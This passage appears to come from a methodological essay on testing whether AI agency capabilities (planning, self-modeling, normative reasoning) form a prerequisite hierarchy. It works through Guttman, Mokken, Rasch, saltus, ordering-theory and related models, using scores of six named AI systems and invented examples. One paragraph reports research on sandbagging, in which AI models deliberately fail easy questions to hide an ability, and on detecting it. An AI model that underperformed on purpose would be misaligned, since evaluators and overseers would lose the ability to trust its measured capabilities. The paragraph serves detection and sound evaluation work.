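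The two tables also give different orders. Self-awareness is tied for easiest with a pass mark of 2 and tied for hardest with a pass mark of 3, because a system can score 2 by reciting fixed facts about itself but has to model its current state and abilities accurately to score 3. Only the higher mark is close to self-modeling. Four systems reach that mark on goal formation, which includes planning, and only Airi reaches it on self-awareness. This is consistent with the hypothesis that self-modeling needs planning, but the evidence is a single system that has both. The scale has no dimension for normative reasoning, so it can't test that part of the hierarchy.

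The order changes again in the Ambient band. With a pass mark of 2, five systems pass on cognitive autonomy and creative agency, but only two pass on environmental agency, which was the easier one in the Active band. Reproducibility is still the same in both bands, 0.976 or 0.952 depending on how errors are counted, because each table has one system that does not fit that table's order.

### Why the perfect pattern proves little

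A perfect table can arise by chance. To estimate how often, one can keep the number of passes on each dimension fixed and assign them to the six systems at random. This treats the dimensions as unrelated, as does the simpler of the two chance measures that Kenny and Rubin (1977) suggested in *Estimating chance reproducibility in Guttman Scaling*. With a pass mark of 3, a perfect pattern would come up about once in 14,580 random assignments.

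Most of that improbability comes from Airi, which has the only pass on four of the seven dimensions. The other five systems alone would form a perfect pattern in one deal out of 25. Hermes, Manus and Claude Code also have identical rows and are the same kind of product, so they may be closer to one case than to three. If one counts them as a single case, a perfect pattern comes up in two deals out of nine, which isn't surprising.

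Few rows give evidence about the order of the dimensions. Airi passes on every dimension and ChatGPT fails on all of them, so both would fit any order. Only Siri's row is evidence that environmental agency comes before cognitive autonomy and goal formation. The table gives no evidence about the order of the last four dimensions, because no system passes on some of them and fails on the others.

The way Presgraves scored the systems weakens the pattern further. Presgraves, the only rater, observed Airi for about eleven months but scored the other five systems provisionally from documentation, system prompts and directly observed product behavior. The rule was to award the highest level that the available evidence supported, so missing evidence of a capability would lower a system's score. The four dimensions that only Airi passes are temporal persistence, social agency, creative agency and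 self-awareness. A companion program would be designed to have these capabilities, and eleven months of conversation would reveal them much better than documentation would. Presgraves discloses the conflict of interest and adds that the scale was developed alongside the systems it was first meant to score.

Small disagreements between raters could also break the pattern. If ChatGPT had scored 3 instead of 2 for temporal persistence, it would have passed on that capability while failing on environmental agency. A one-point change in any of five other scores would also have broken the pattern. A second rater who hadn't seen the first rater's scores would help show how likely such changes are.

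### Where the coefficients mislead

Better data would solve the problems with this example, but not those with the coefficients. For testing prerequisites, the worst problem is how many real exceptions the coefficients tolerate. Suppose researchers test 100 systems on each of the three agency capabilities. Fifteen systems can reason about norms but can't plan or model themselves, and the other 85 fit the proposed order. If the pass rates still put planning first and normative reasoning last, the total-score count gives 30 errors in 300 results, so reproducibility is 0.90, which meets the conventional minimum even though 15 systems contradict the hierarchy.

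The coefficients can also be too strict, because Guttman's model doesn't allow for chance. Reproducibility counts an unlucky run and a real exception to the order as the same kind of error. The Valencia notes give the example of students who can't believe an exam question is so easy, read something complicated into it, and get it wrong. Reichenheim, Moraes and Bastos (2026) note in *Guttman error graphs* that inconsistencies always arise in practice.

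The choice of systems can also inflate the coefficients. Linacre (2000), in *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data*, simulated test results in which stronger subjects were more likely, but not certain, to pass. Reproducibility depended on how widely the subjects' abilities varied, and hardly at all on the number of tests or subjects. It reached 0.90 only when abilities varied widely. Similarly, if one adds five systems that pass everything and five that fail everything to the table of Active scores with a pass mark of 2, reproducibility by the total-score count rises from 0.952 to 0.982 and scalability from 0.67 to 0.95, although the ten new systems provide no evidence about the order. Including both the newest agents and some very old chatbots in a study would raise the coefficients in much the same way.

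Researchers also use the name "coefficient of scalability" for different formulas. Menzel's 1953 version accounts for the systems' totals as well as the pass rates, and would rise only to 0.80 with the ten extra systems. Another version, related to Loevinger's *H*, compares the errors with the number expected if the tests were unrelated. Linacre found that the two versions gave very different values for the same simulated data, even though people apply the same minimum of about 0.60 to both. He concluded that the coefficients "have little to offer in evaluating data quality".

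Researchers can also improve the result by changing the tests after seeing the data. The school example originally had six statements and a reproducibility of 0.72, which rose to 0.80 when the Valencia notes dropped the statement with the most errors. This is normal when building a questionnaire, but in a test of a hierarchy it removes evidence against the hypothesis. Dropping temporal persistence from the Active scores would also make the table with a pass mark of 2 perfect.

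Merging tests causes a milder version of the same problem. *Scaling of Early Social Cognitive Skills* combined pairs of tasks that were about equally hard and gave an infant credit for passing either one. This avoids ordering tied tasks arbitrarily, but it hides any case in which an infant passed one task and failed the other. Merging is reasonable if the tasks measure the same skill. Merging planning with self-modeling would be a mistake, because we want to find out whether a system can have one without the other.

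### What the method is still good for

Guttman scaling is still a sensible first step, mainly because the sorted table shows every exception and which system it comes from, whereas a single coefficient can hide them. For example, one of the scales simulated by Reichenheim and colleagues counted as strong overall, but for individual pairs of items the errors ranged from none to 66.9% of the number expected by chance.

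Among the Active scores, Claude Code's 1 for temporal persistence is worth checking. The score means that Claude Code keeps context only within a single session. A researcher could test that by giving it some facts, starting a new session and seeing whether it uses them. If it does, the score was wrong and the exception may disappear. If it doesn't, Claude Code does have cognitive autonomy without temporal persistence, at least at level 2.

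Guttman scaling also works for small samples and for subjects that are hard to match. *The development of early social cognitive skills in neurogenetic syndromes* used it to test whether children with one of three genetic syndromes acquire social skills in the usual order. Because the researchers were looking for a sequence within each child, they didn't need to match the groups for age or ability. AI systems are at least as hard to match, since they differ in size, training and tools.

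Guttman scaling has also been applied to software. *The Use of Electronic Data Capture Tools in Clinical Trials* used a Guttman scale to rank the systems that clinical trials use to collect data, from basic to advanced. But it assumed that a system with the advanced features has the basic ones "by definition", and we can't assume that about normative reasoning and planning in an agency framework.

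Some researchers now use reproducibility only as a preliminary check. *Assessing early childhood developmental functioning in the parental screening tool* first checked for reproducibility above 0.9, then fitted a Rasch model, which treats passing as probabilistic. For AI systems, the Rasch model matters more than the reproducibility check because their results vary from run to run.

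## Testing for a probabilistic order with Mokken and Rasch models

Suppose a system has all three agency capabilities but passes each test only 90% of the time, because it occasionally misreads a question or loses its place. If it takes each test once, it has an 18% chance of producing a pattern that the hierarchy forbids, such as passing on normative reasoning and failing on planning. Among fifty such systems, about nine would appear to break the order, even though all fifty have every capability. A method that allows no errors would therefore reject a true hierarchy. The method has to allow some errors, but few enough that it doesn't accept a false hierarchy. One way to judge the number of errors is to compare it with the number expected if the capabilities were unrelated.

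### Loevinger's *H*

The American psychologist Jane Loevinger proposed this comparison in the 1940s:

*H* = 1 − observed errors / expected errors

*H* counts Guttman errors (a pass on the harder test and a fail on the easier one) in each pair of tests. If the two tests were unrelated, the expected number of errors would be:

expected errors = fails on the easier test × passes on the harder test / number of systems

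*H* is 1 if there are no errors, 0 if there are as many as chance would produce, and negative if there are more. One can calculate it for a single pair of tests, for one test (by adding up the errors in every pair that includes it), or for a whole scale (by adding up the errors in all pairs).

In 1971 the Dutch political scientist Robert Mokken built a scaling method around this coefficient. *Mokken Scale Analysis* (van Schuur, 2003) places it between Guttman scaling and models that specify an exact formula for the chance of passing. *A tutorial on how to do a Mokken scale analysis* (Sijtsma and van der Ark, 2017) gives the usual rules of thumb. A scale is weak if *H* is at least 0.3 but below 0.4, medium if it is at least 0.4 but below 0.5, and strong from 0.5 up. Below 0.3, the tests don't form a usable scale. Every pair of tests must also have a positive *H*, and each test's own *H* must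 reach a minimum that the researcher chooses, usually 0.3.

### *H* for the Active scores

With a pass mark of 2, the Active scores that Presgraves gave to six AI systems fit a cumulative order except for Claude Code's result on temporal persistence. All six systems pass on environmental agency, goal formation and self-awareness, so errors are possible only in the six pairs of dimensions that include none of these three.

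| Easier dimension | Harder dimension | Expected errors | Observed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal persistence | Cognitive autonomy | 1 × 4 / 6 = 0.67 | 1 |
| Temporal persistence | Creative agency | 1 × 4 / 6 = 0.67 | 1 |
| Temporal persistence | Social agency | 1 × 1 / 6 = 0.17 | 0 |
| Cognitive autonomy | Creative agency (tied) | 2 × 4 / 6 = 1.33 | 0 |
| Cognitive autonomy | Social agency | 2 × 1 / 6 = 0.33 | 0 |
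| Creative agency | Social agency | 2 × 1 / 6 = 0.33 | 0 |
| Total | | 3.50 | 2 |

*H* for the whole table is 1 − 2 / 3.5, or about 0.43, which makes this a medium scale by the rules of thumb. This is much weaker support for a scale than the table's reproducibility of at least 0.95. The three pairs that include temporal persistence have two errors, compared with 1.5 expected by chance, so its own *H* is 1 − 2 / 1.5, or −0.33. A Mokken scale can't include a test with a negative *H*, so these dimensions don't form one, regardless of the overall *H*.

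Even the *H* of 0.43 is weak evidence of an order. If one again assigns the passes on each dimension to the six systems at random, about one assignment in five gives an *H* at least this high. A single score can also change *H* a lot. If Claude Code had scored 2 instead of 1 on temporal persistence, *H* would have been 1.

Adding five systems that pass everything and five that fail everything raises *H*, as it does reproducibility. *H* goes from 0.43 to 0.97 because the number of errors expected by chance increases from 3.5 to about 60, while the observed number stays at two. The value for temporal persistence rises from −0.33 to 0.89 for the same reason.

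The result has little bearing on the agency hierarchy. Every system passes goal formation and self-awareness, the dimensions closest to planning and self-modeling, so both drop out of the calculation.

### Mokken's four assumptions

Mokken's method assumes that all the tests measure one latent ability, an unobserved quantity inferred from the pattern of results. For the agency hierarchy, this means that tests of planning, self-modeling and normative reasoning would measure the same ability at different levels of difficulty. That is a strong assumption, and similar ones have failed for AI. Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, gave 192 language models more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. They needed three abilities to describe the results: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context.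 Some benchmarks ranked the models in roughly opposite orders, because one rewarded refusing harmful requests and another rewarded answering harmless ones.

A set of items can have a respectable *H* even if it measures two abilities. Sijtsma and van der Ark analyzed 541 heart patients' answers to seven items about gloomy moods and seven about shyness. *H* for all 14 items was 0.36. A program that builds scales from items that reach a minimum *H* put 13 of them on one scale when the minimum was 0.3, and separated the mood items from the shyness items only at 0.4. Sijtsma and van der Ark recommend running the program with a series of minimums from 0 to 0.55. If planning tests and normative tests split into separate scales as the minimum rises, they probably don't measure one ability.

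Local independence is the assumption that, among systems of equal ability, passing one test doesn't make passing another more likely. Two tests scored by the same AI judge may violate it, because a style that the judge scores highly will raise a system's results on both. More importantly, a strict prerequisite also violates it. Suppose normative reasoning can't work without planning, and some systems of a given ability can plan while others can't. Only those that can plan will pass the normative test, so the two results are related even among equally able systems. Mokken's method is therefore better suited to testing a difficulty order than to testing the dependence claim in the registered hypothesis.

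The method also assumes that the chance of passing a test never falls as ability rises. Some safety benchmarks would probably violate this assumption if put on the same scale as capability tests, since Desai and colleagues found that more capable models tended to do worse on privacy and unsafe behavior.

With these three assumptions, a researcher can rank systems by how many tests they pass. To rank the tests as well, the researcher must also assume that the curves of different tests don't cross, which is called invariant item ordering. For example, if planning is easier than normative reasoning for weak systems, it must not be harder than normative reasoning for strong ones.

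### Why a high *H* does not establish the order

A level framework needs invariant item ordering, because level 2 should come after level 1 for every system. Suppose 30% of weak systems pass a planning test and 40% pass a normative reasoning test, while 90% of strong systems pass the planning test and 70% pass the normative one. If half the systems are weak, 60% of all systems pass the planning test and 55% pass the normative one. The averages put planning first, but that order is wrong for the weak half, which pass the normative test more often.

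*H* can't detect whether curves cross. In *Mokken scale analysis as time goes by*, Sijtsma, Meijer and van der Ark (2011) drew one pair of curves that cross and one that don't. With the same normal distribution of ability, both pairs had an *H* of 0.40. The same problem appeared in a real questionnaire, described in *Construction of a questionnaire based on the Health Action Process Approach*. Its 27 questions for parents about brushing their children's teeth had an *H* of 0.45, but the order of the questions still varied with the parents' total scores.

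Tests can also keep their order when *H* is low. Sijtsma and colleagues analyzed a questionnaire about how 268 boys saw themselves. The questions on athletic competence had an *H* of only 0.22, yet their order showed no significant violations. *H* measures how precisely total scores rank the people or systems tested, not whether the tests keep their order.

Many researchers skip the second check. Sijtsma and van der Ark looked at recent papers that used Mokken's method and found that 97% reported *H* or a related coefficient, but only 22% reported results on invariant item ordering.

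The standard check works on one pair of tests at a time:

1. Leave out the two tests and add up each system's passes on all the others. This is its rest score.
2. Group the systems by rest score, so that each group contains systems of similar ability.
3. Compare the pass rates on the two tests within each group.
4. Where the order is the reverse of the overall order by more than a small margin (0.03 for pass/fail results), use a significance test to see whether chance could explain the reversal.

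Three tests are far too few for this. Leaving out planning and normative reasoning leaves only self-modeling, which divides the systems into just two groups, those that pass and those that fail. A researcher needs many items for each capability.

Finding no significant reversals isn't enough to establish a meaningful order either, because the items may be almost equally difficult. A coefficient called *H*<sup>T</sup> measures how consistently the subjects order the items. It is calculated like *H*, but with subjects and items swapped, and its suggested minimum is also 0.3. In the boys' questionnaire, five of the six sets of questions had no significant reversals, but their *H*<sup>T</sup> values ranged from only 0.01 to 0.15.

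On a test graded from 0 to 5, a system's chance of reaching at least level 3 is one curve and its chance of reaching at least level 4 is another. Sijtsma and colleagues show that the curves for two tests' average scores can cross even if none of these level curves cross between the tests. A framework with graded levels should therefore compare average scores within each group.

### The Rasch model

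In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model that gives an exact chance of passing:

chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(ability − difficulty)</sup>)

Here e is about 2.718, and ability and difficulty are on the same scale. A system whose ability equals a test's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. Suppose a system has an ability of 1, the planning test has a difficulty of 0, and the normative test has a difficulty of 2. The system's chance of passing is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−1</sup>), or 73%, on the planning test and 1 / (1 + e<sup>1</sup>), or 27%, on the normative test.

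Since the model assumes local independence, one can multiply these chances. The system has a 53% chance of passing only the planning test and a 7% chance of passing only the normative reasoning test. So even when the Rasch model is exactly right, some systems will pass the harder test and fail the easier one.

The ratio between those two chances is about 7.4 to 1 for a system of any ability, because it depends only on the difference in difficulty. So among systems that pass exactly one of the two tests, about 88% should pass the planning test, whether the systems are weak or strong. If the share is 88% among strong systems but 40% among weak ones, the Rasch model is wrong for these tests.

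If systems with an ability of 1 have a 27% chance of passing the normative test, each of them might pass 27% of fresh versions, or 27% of them might pass nearly every version while the rest fail nearly every one. Researchers can't tell which is true from one round of testing. If it's the first, a system that passes on normative reasoning and fails on planning may just have been lucky. If it's the second, the system may really have normative reasoning without planning, which would make the hierarchy false. Researchers can rarely test a person hundreds of times, but they can do this with an AI system, so they should retest every apparent exception on new items.

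An exception might also be deliberate, because an AI system could hide an ability by failing easy questions on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. Rivera and colleagues instructed models to underperform, then looked for patterns of answers that didn't fit the models' overall ability. They caught 90% of cases where a model underperformed only on certain categories of question, but also flagged 10% of honest runs. The method worked less well when a model underperformed on everything, because the model just looked weaker. Models trained to sandbag would probably be harder to catch than ones prompted to do it.

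But researchers shouldn't discard a system merely because its pattern is unusual. Sijtsma and van der Ark suggest repeating an analysis without the people who have the most Guttman errors, and consider it justified to leave them out if a few of them change the results greatly. In a test of a hierarchy of AI capabilities, the systems with the most Guttman errors could be the ones that refute it.

### Curves that cross

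In the Rasch model, all the curves have the same shape and differ only in position, so they never cross. The two-parameter model also gives each test a discrimination, which sets how sharply the test separates weaker systems from stronger ones:

chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)</sup>)

Suppose the planning test has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2, and the normative test has a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 0.5.

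| Ability | Chance of passing on planning | Chance of passing on normative reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 12% | 32% |
| 0 | 50% | 44% |
| 1 | 88% | 56% |

Planning has the lower difficulty, but weak systems are more likely to pass normative reasoning than planning. This could easily happen with real tests. A computer-checked plan is usually either right or wrong, so the planning curve may rise steeply with ability. A small model can get some credit on a moral dilemma by listing familiar considerations, and even a leading model may miss points that an expert had in mind, so the normative curve may be much flatter.

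A Rasch analysis of the same results would still rank one test as easier than the other for everyone, because the model's formula allows no other outcome. That ranking is evidence for a hierarchy only if the model fits the data. Some supporters of the Rasch model hold that when it doesn't fit, researchers should improve the tests, as they would repair a scale that gives inconsistent weights. When testing for a hierarchy, this is reasonable only if the researchers find an actual fault in a test.

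### Wilson's saltus model

Both models treat development as gradual progress along one scale. Level frameworks often suggest instead that a system abruptly gets better at a whole kind of task when it reaches a new stage. In 1989, Mark Wilson, a psychometrician at the University of California, Berkeley, published a model for detecting such changes, which he called saltus, Latin for "leap".

In the Rasch model, ability minus difficulty gives the logarithm of the odds of passing (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing). Saltus adds a shift:

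log odds of passing = ability − difficulty + shift

The researcher sorts the tests into kinds, such as planning and self-modeling, and decides how many stages to look for. The analysis then estimates which stage each system is probably in and how much each stage shifts the difficulty of each kind of test. Suppose self-modeling tests have a difficulty of 1 at the lower stage and the higher stage reduces it by 2, while the difficulty of planning tests stays the same. A system with an ability of 0 would have a 27% chance of passing a self-modeling test at the lower stage and a 73% chance at the higher one. Its chance of passing a planning test would be the same at both.

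A shift can also be negative. In the 1970s the psychologist Robert Siegler had children predict which side of a balance scale would go down. In some problems, the heavier side went down even though the other side's weights were farther from the middle. Young children who considered only weight got these right. Older children who had noticed that distance also matters, but didn't know how to combine it with weight, often guessed and did worse. A Rasch model with a single order of difficulty can't represent a kind of problem that gets harder as children's thinking becomes more advanced.

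If saltus predicted results on new tests better than the Rasch model did, that would be evidence of stages. It wouldn't show that the stages are cumulative, because some of the systems that leap on self-modeling might be unable to plan. The groups could also reflect something other than stages of agency, such as which systems have a scaffold with memory.

### Faulty items and translated items

These methods have already proved useful for checking AI benchmarks. In *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) used a method inspired by Loevinger's *H* to find items with wrong answer keys, unclear wording or faulty grading. For each pair of items, they find the never-decreasing curve that best predicts one result from the other and calculate how much of the variation it explains, adding a minus sign if the two results tend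 to move in opposite directions. An item with a low average across its pairs doesn't behave like the rest of the test, so a person should review it.

Hardy and colleagues tried this on three AI benchmarks in which reviewers had already identified bad items. The method ranked a random bad item as more suspicious than a random good one 91% of the time on high-school mathematics, 87% on grade-school mathematics and 86% on a set of exam questions. The ordinary correlation between items did about as well, at 89%, 87% and 87%. The new coefficient had a clearer advantage over Loevinger's *H* in small samples. Hardy and colleagues repeatedly drew 50 respondents and 200 items, and ranked more than a hundred statistics by how well each found bad items. The new coefficient had an average rank of about 13, compared with about 35 for the single-item version of *H*.

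The method is useful for finding faulty test items before looking for an order, but it assumes that most items measure the same thing, and it doesn't show why an item stands out. If normative reasoning were separate from planning, a few normative items in a large planning test would look faulty even if nothing were wrong with them. Hardy and colleagues recommend applying the method within clusters of items when a test measures several things. For the agency hierarchy, that means screening planning items only against other planning items.

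Even sound items may not keep their order of difficulty when translated. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested about 100 language models on two translated benchmarks, one of 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages and one of 400 exam questions in seven. They fitted a Rasch model separately for each language and compared the resulting orders of difficulty. The average correlation between two languages was 0.498 for the mathematics problems and 0.524 for the exam questions. For the mathematics problems, the correlation was 0.718 between German and Russian but only 0.190 between French and Telugu.

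Even after allowing for some languages being harder overall, Dhar and colleagues found that 48% of the mathematics problems they checked, and 32% of the exam questions, were significantly easier or harder than in English. Discrimination was much less consistent across languages than difficulty, with an average correlation of only about 0.10. Estimates from separate halves of the models agreed well within a language, so noise is unlikely to be the main reason.

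The arithmetic in a word problem is the same in Telugu as in French, so the problem's difficulty for a model must depend partly on the wording and on the model's training data. The same is probably true of a moral dilemma. However, all the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and leading models may be more consistent. The result also concerns the order of single items, and an average over a hundred planning problems should be much steadier than any one of them. The result is more worrying for frameworks that use one yes-or-no question to decide whether a system has reached a level.

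### How many systems are enough?

Psychometric studies usually test many people on few questions, while AI studies test perhaps a few dozen systems on thousands of questions. In simulations published in 2014, Straat, van der Ark and Sijtsma found that reliably sorting items into Mokken scales takes roughly 250 to 500 people if the items are good, and 1,250 to 1,750 if they are poor. No sample of leading AI agents is close to that size, especially if related models count as less than one case each.

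Adding questions gives a more precise estimate of each system's ability and makes apparent exceptions easier to check, but it doesn't increase the number of systems. Repeating the test doesn't either, so a researcher who tests six systems a hundred times each and enters them as 600 systems will get a misleadingly precise *H*.

The difficulty order estimated from a small sample can also be wrong. Kuijpers, van der Ark and colleagues (2016), in *Bias in Point Estimates and Standard Errors of Mokken's Scalability Coefficients*, point out that *H* is estimated as if the order in the sample were the true one. Suppose seven systems pass only on planning and five pass only on normative reasoning. The usual method ranks planning as easier and counts five errors. If two of the seven had instead passed only on normative reasoning, it would have ranked normative reasoning as easier and again counted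 five errors. Because the method takes the order from the results, it always counts the smaller group as the errors. Someone testing a registered order should instead count errors against that order, even if the pass rates suggest a different one.

Only systems that pass on normative reasoning can contradict the claim that it requires planning, so the most useful sample size is the number of independent systems that pass. If there are 14 such systems and all of them can plan, the true rate of exceptions could still be as high as 19%, with 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 5%, a researcher would need 59 such systems with no exceptions.

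A two-parameter or saltus model has too many parameters to estimate reliably from a few dozen related systems. It makes more sense to report *H* with a range from resampling whole families of AI models, compare the order of pass rates in the weaker and stronger halves of the sample, and retest every exception.

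## Testing for branches and prerequisites

Guttman, Mokken and Rasch scaling all arrange capabilities on a single line, but prerequisites can also branch. People put on their socks before their shoes, for example, but a shirt can go on at any point. Mathematicians call this a partial order, because it can leave some pairs unordered. Three capabilities can form 19 partial orders, and only six are single lines.

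In one plausible branch, self-modeling and normative reasoning both require planning, but neither requires the other. This allows five of the eight possible patterns of results. Four of these fit the line from planning through self-modeling to normative reasoning, and the fifth is planning and normative reasoning without self-modeling. The registered hypothesis rules out the fifth pattern, so a real system that showed it would refute the hypothesis.

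A single scale can hide a branch. Suppose 50 systems are split evenly among the five allowed patterns. Every system that passes on self-modeling or normative reasoning also passes on planning. But ten systems have self-modeling without normative reasoning and ten have the reverse, so the data give no order for those two. Loevinger's *H* for the whole set is still 0.50, and the results also meet Mokken's minimums for pairs and single tests. A researcher who looked only at these rules of thumb would report a strong scale. The branch shows up in the *H* for self-modeling and normative reasoning as a pair, which is only 0.17.

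### Checking one pair at a time

Ordering theory tests capabilities in pairs, without assuming that they all form a single sequence. Peter Airasian and William Bart introduced it to teachers and test designers in a 1973 article in Educational Technology. *The Analysis of Dominance Matrices* (Reynolds, 1976) explains the logic. If planning is a prerequisite for self-modeling, a system that has only planning confirms the order, and a system that has only self-modeling disconfirms it. Systems with both capabilities or neither are consistent with either order. A researcher checks every pair and draws an arrow wherever there are few or no disconfirming cases. The arrows may form a single line, a branching structure or several unconnected groups.

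Here are invented results for 40 models:

| | Pass self-modeling | Fail self-modeling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass planning | 14 | 12 | 26 |
| Fail planning | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Total | 16 | 24 | 40 |

Two models pass only the self-modeling test. If the two tests were unrelated, the expected number would be 14 × 16 / 40 = 5.6, and with these pass rates, two or fewer would occur by chance in about one in 63 samples. So the tests are probably related. But if the other capability were a strict prerequisite for self-modeling, no model would pass only the self-modeling test.

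One could set a tolerance for exceptions. Two of the 40 models pass on self-modeling but fail on planning, which is 5%, so planning would count as a prerequisite with a tolerance of 5% but not with one of 4%. As with reproducibility, adding ten old chatbots that fail both tests would improve the figure, to 4%. It is better to divide by the 16 models that pass on self-modeling, which gives 12.5%, because only those models can be exceptions.

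Researchers should also check that a method can reject a wrong order. Phillips and Kane, in *On Validating Learning Hierarchies*, gave 111 children in grades 3 to 6 two tests of addition, one with the subtasks in logical order and one with the same items in random order. Their index of transfer between neighboring items validated both orders, probably because a child who can already add will pass every item in any order. In the 40-model example, the reverse claim, that planning requires self-modeling, does much worse than the original, since 12 of the 26 models that can plan lack self-modeling.

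*Some results of ordering theory for guttman scaling* reports that four or more items are very unlikely to form a Guttman scale, which is a reason to doubt frameworks that put six or seven levels in a single linear order. *Inference Procedures for Ordering Theory* (1977) provides a permutation test, which uses random reshuffling to compare a proposed hierarchy with the one in the data.

### Are the two exceptions noise?

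Reynolds criticized an early form of ordering theory for treating every disconfirming case as error, because some may show that the items measure more than one thing. His own procedure sorts items into separate chains. When he tried it on questions about how closely people would accept members of three ethnic groups, it found one chain for each group. Treating the exceptions to a single chain as error would have hidden that structure.

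Whether error can explain two exceptions depends on how often the tests are wrong. Suppose the strict order is true and each test gives the wrong result at a known rate, *e*. A model with both capabilities will appear to have only self-modeling if it slips up on the planning test. A model with neither will appear to have only self-modeling if it passes that test by luck. A model that can only plan would need both kinds of error at once. If the two exceptions are errors, about 28 of the models really have both capabilities or neither, and about 12 can only plan, so:

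expected false exceptions = 28 × *e* × (1 − *e*) + 12 × *e*<sup>2</sup>

| Error rate of each test | Expected false exceptions | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 | 75% |
| 5% | 1.4 | 40% |
| 2% | 0.6 | 11% |
| 1% | 0.3 | 3% |

Two exceptions are no evidence against the hierarchy if the tests have a 5% error rate, but they are hard to dismiss if the rate is 1%. If false positives and false negatives occur at different rates, the rates that matter most are the planning test's false negative rate and the self-modeling test's false positive rate.

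Researchers can estimate these error rates by asking more than one question about each capability. In *A test of inclusion which allows for errors of measurement*, White and Clark (1973) derived a test for the claim that everyone with one skill also has another, with formulas for two or three questions per skill. Disagreements between two questions about the same skill show how noisy the questions are. If four of the 40 models pass one planning question and fail an equally hard one, and both kinds of error are equally common, the error rate is about 5%.

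Retesting the two models can show whether they are real exceptions, which the totals can't do at that rate. A model that can plan would fail three new planning tests in a row only once in 8,000 tries. If one of the two fails all three and keeps passing new self-modeling tests, bad luck is no longer a reasonable explanation.

This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, and some aren't. A model that always writes its plans in a format the checker can't read will fail every time. The fresh tests should therefore include different formats, and somebody should read the failed plans.

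Retesting only the exceptions would also be unfair, because it can remove exceptions but never add any. One of the 14 models that passed both tests may have passed the planning test by luck, and it would become an exception if it failed a retest. The researcher should therefore retest all 16 models that passed the self-modeling test.

### Listing the allowed combinations

Checking capabilities in pairs can miss a prerequisite that has an alternative. Suppose a system can resolve a conflict between duties either by predicting where each option leads, which takes planning, or by asking whether it could keep to a policy given its own limits, which takes self-modeling. Normative reasoning would then require at least one of the two. Ordering theory would find no prerequisite for it, because some systems would have it without planning and others without self-modeling, even though no system would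 have it without either.

Knowledge space theory, introduced in 1985 by the mathematical psychologists Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne, can represent this. It describes each person by a knowledge state, the set of problems they can solve, and a hierarchy by a list of the states that can occur. The line allows four states and the branch allows five. The version with alternative prerequisites allows seven, since it rules out only the state that contains normative reasoning alone.

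Ünlü (2007), in *Nonparametric item response theory axioms and properties under nonlinearity*, explains that two people are incomparable in this theory when each can solve a problem that the other can't. This resembles Dung's rule for comparing agency profiles. Ünlü also expects models that place both people and items on a line to fail to fit many real data sets.

A list of states also shows the possible routes from no capabilities to all of them, which the software guide *Knowledge Space Theory* (Stahl and Hockemeyer, 2026) calls learning paths. The line has one learning path, while the branch has two, because a system that has acquired planning can add either self-modeling or normative reasoning next.

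The drawback is the number of states. Ünlü cites an experiment with 50 items that produced between several hundred and several thousand states. A Guttman scale of 50 items would allow 51, and with no order there would be more than a quadrillion. So even a structure that rules out almost all possible states can leave far more than there are AI systems to test. ALEKS, a teaching program based on the theory, has had millions of students, but with only a few dozen AI systems, it makes more sense to work with a handful of broad capabilities than with single test items.

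Another option is inductive item tree analysis, which counts the counterexamples for every pair of items, generates candidate orders, and keeps the one that fits best. *MCAR-IITA* tested how many answers can be missing before the method stops working. On average, it recovered the structure with up to 28% of answers missing in error-free simulations, 20% in simulations with noise, and 15% in data from PISA, an international test of school students. The gaps in these tests were random, but those in ARC Prize's table of results probably aren't, so an order derived from a table like that would be unreliable.

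### Building error into the model

Diagnostic classification models treat each capability as something a system either has or lacks. They infer which capabilities a system has from its results on several imperfect test items, and estimate the items' error rates at the same time. An ordinary model of this kind estimates what share of systems has each possible combination of capabilities.

Templin and Bradshaw (2013), in *Hierarchical Diagnostic Classification Models*, turned this into a test of a hierarchy. Their model sets the share of systems with each forbidden combination to zero, which removes three of the eight combinations for the branch and four for the line. The researcher then compares how well this restricted model and an unrestricted one fit the data. The restricted model can't fit better, because it has less freedom, but if it fits much worse, some systems have a combination that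 the hierarchy forbids.

The unrestricted version would estimate what share of the 40 models really have self-modeling without planning. If that share is close to zero, the two exceptions are probably errors. Each model would need to answer several items per capability, though, because a single pass or fail isn't enough to distinguish errors from real combinations of capabilities.

In simulations, Templin and Bradshaw's test detected hierarchies accurately. They also applied it to an English grammar exam, where a hierarchy described the results better than a model that allowed every combination of skills. In *The Use and Misuse of Psychometric Models* (2014), they say the test is meant to falsify proposed hierarchies, which is what agency frameworks need. The usual significance thresholds don't apply, because a hierarchy sets the share of test-takers with certain combinations of skills to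 zero, the lowest value a share can have. Researchers can find the right threshold by simulating data in which the hierarchy is true.

This analysis is still needed even when a Rasch model fits the data well. In *Cognitive Assessment Models With Few Assumptions*, Junker and Sijtsma (2001) studied models in which a task requires several capabilities at once. Their example shows that such models can detect separate capabilities even in data designed to fit the Rasch model well. A set of tests could therefore appear to form a single scale and still depend on separate prerequisite capabilities.

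### Looking for an empty corner

All of these methods sort scores into passes and fails, so they depend on a pass mark. Necessary condition analysis uses the scores themselves. Jan Dul presented it in *Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA)* (2016), arguing that correlation and regression are the wrong tools for testing claims about necessity. In an ordinary regression, a high value on one factor can make up for a low value on another, whereas if planning is necessary for normative reasoning, nothing else can make up for its absence.

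Suppose one plots each model's planning score on the horizontal axis and its normative reasoning score on the vertical axis. If normative reasoning requires planning, the upper left corner should be empty, because no model should combine poor planning with good normative reasoning. The boundary of this empty space is the ceiling. As ERIM's *Chapter 5 NCA’s mathematical backgrounds* explains, models can lie on or below the ceiling but not above it. Models below it are consistent with the claim, since planning ability doesn't guarantee good normative reasoning.

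In the earlier example of how a pass mark can reverse an order, the six imaginary models had planning and normative reasoning scores of (90, 95), (70, 90), (65, 85), (60, 40), (55, 30) and (30, 20). No model with a planning score below 65 scored above 40 on normative reasoning. The effect size is the empty area above the ceiling divided by the area of the smallest rectangle that contains all the scores. With a stepped ceiling, it is 0.58.

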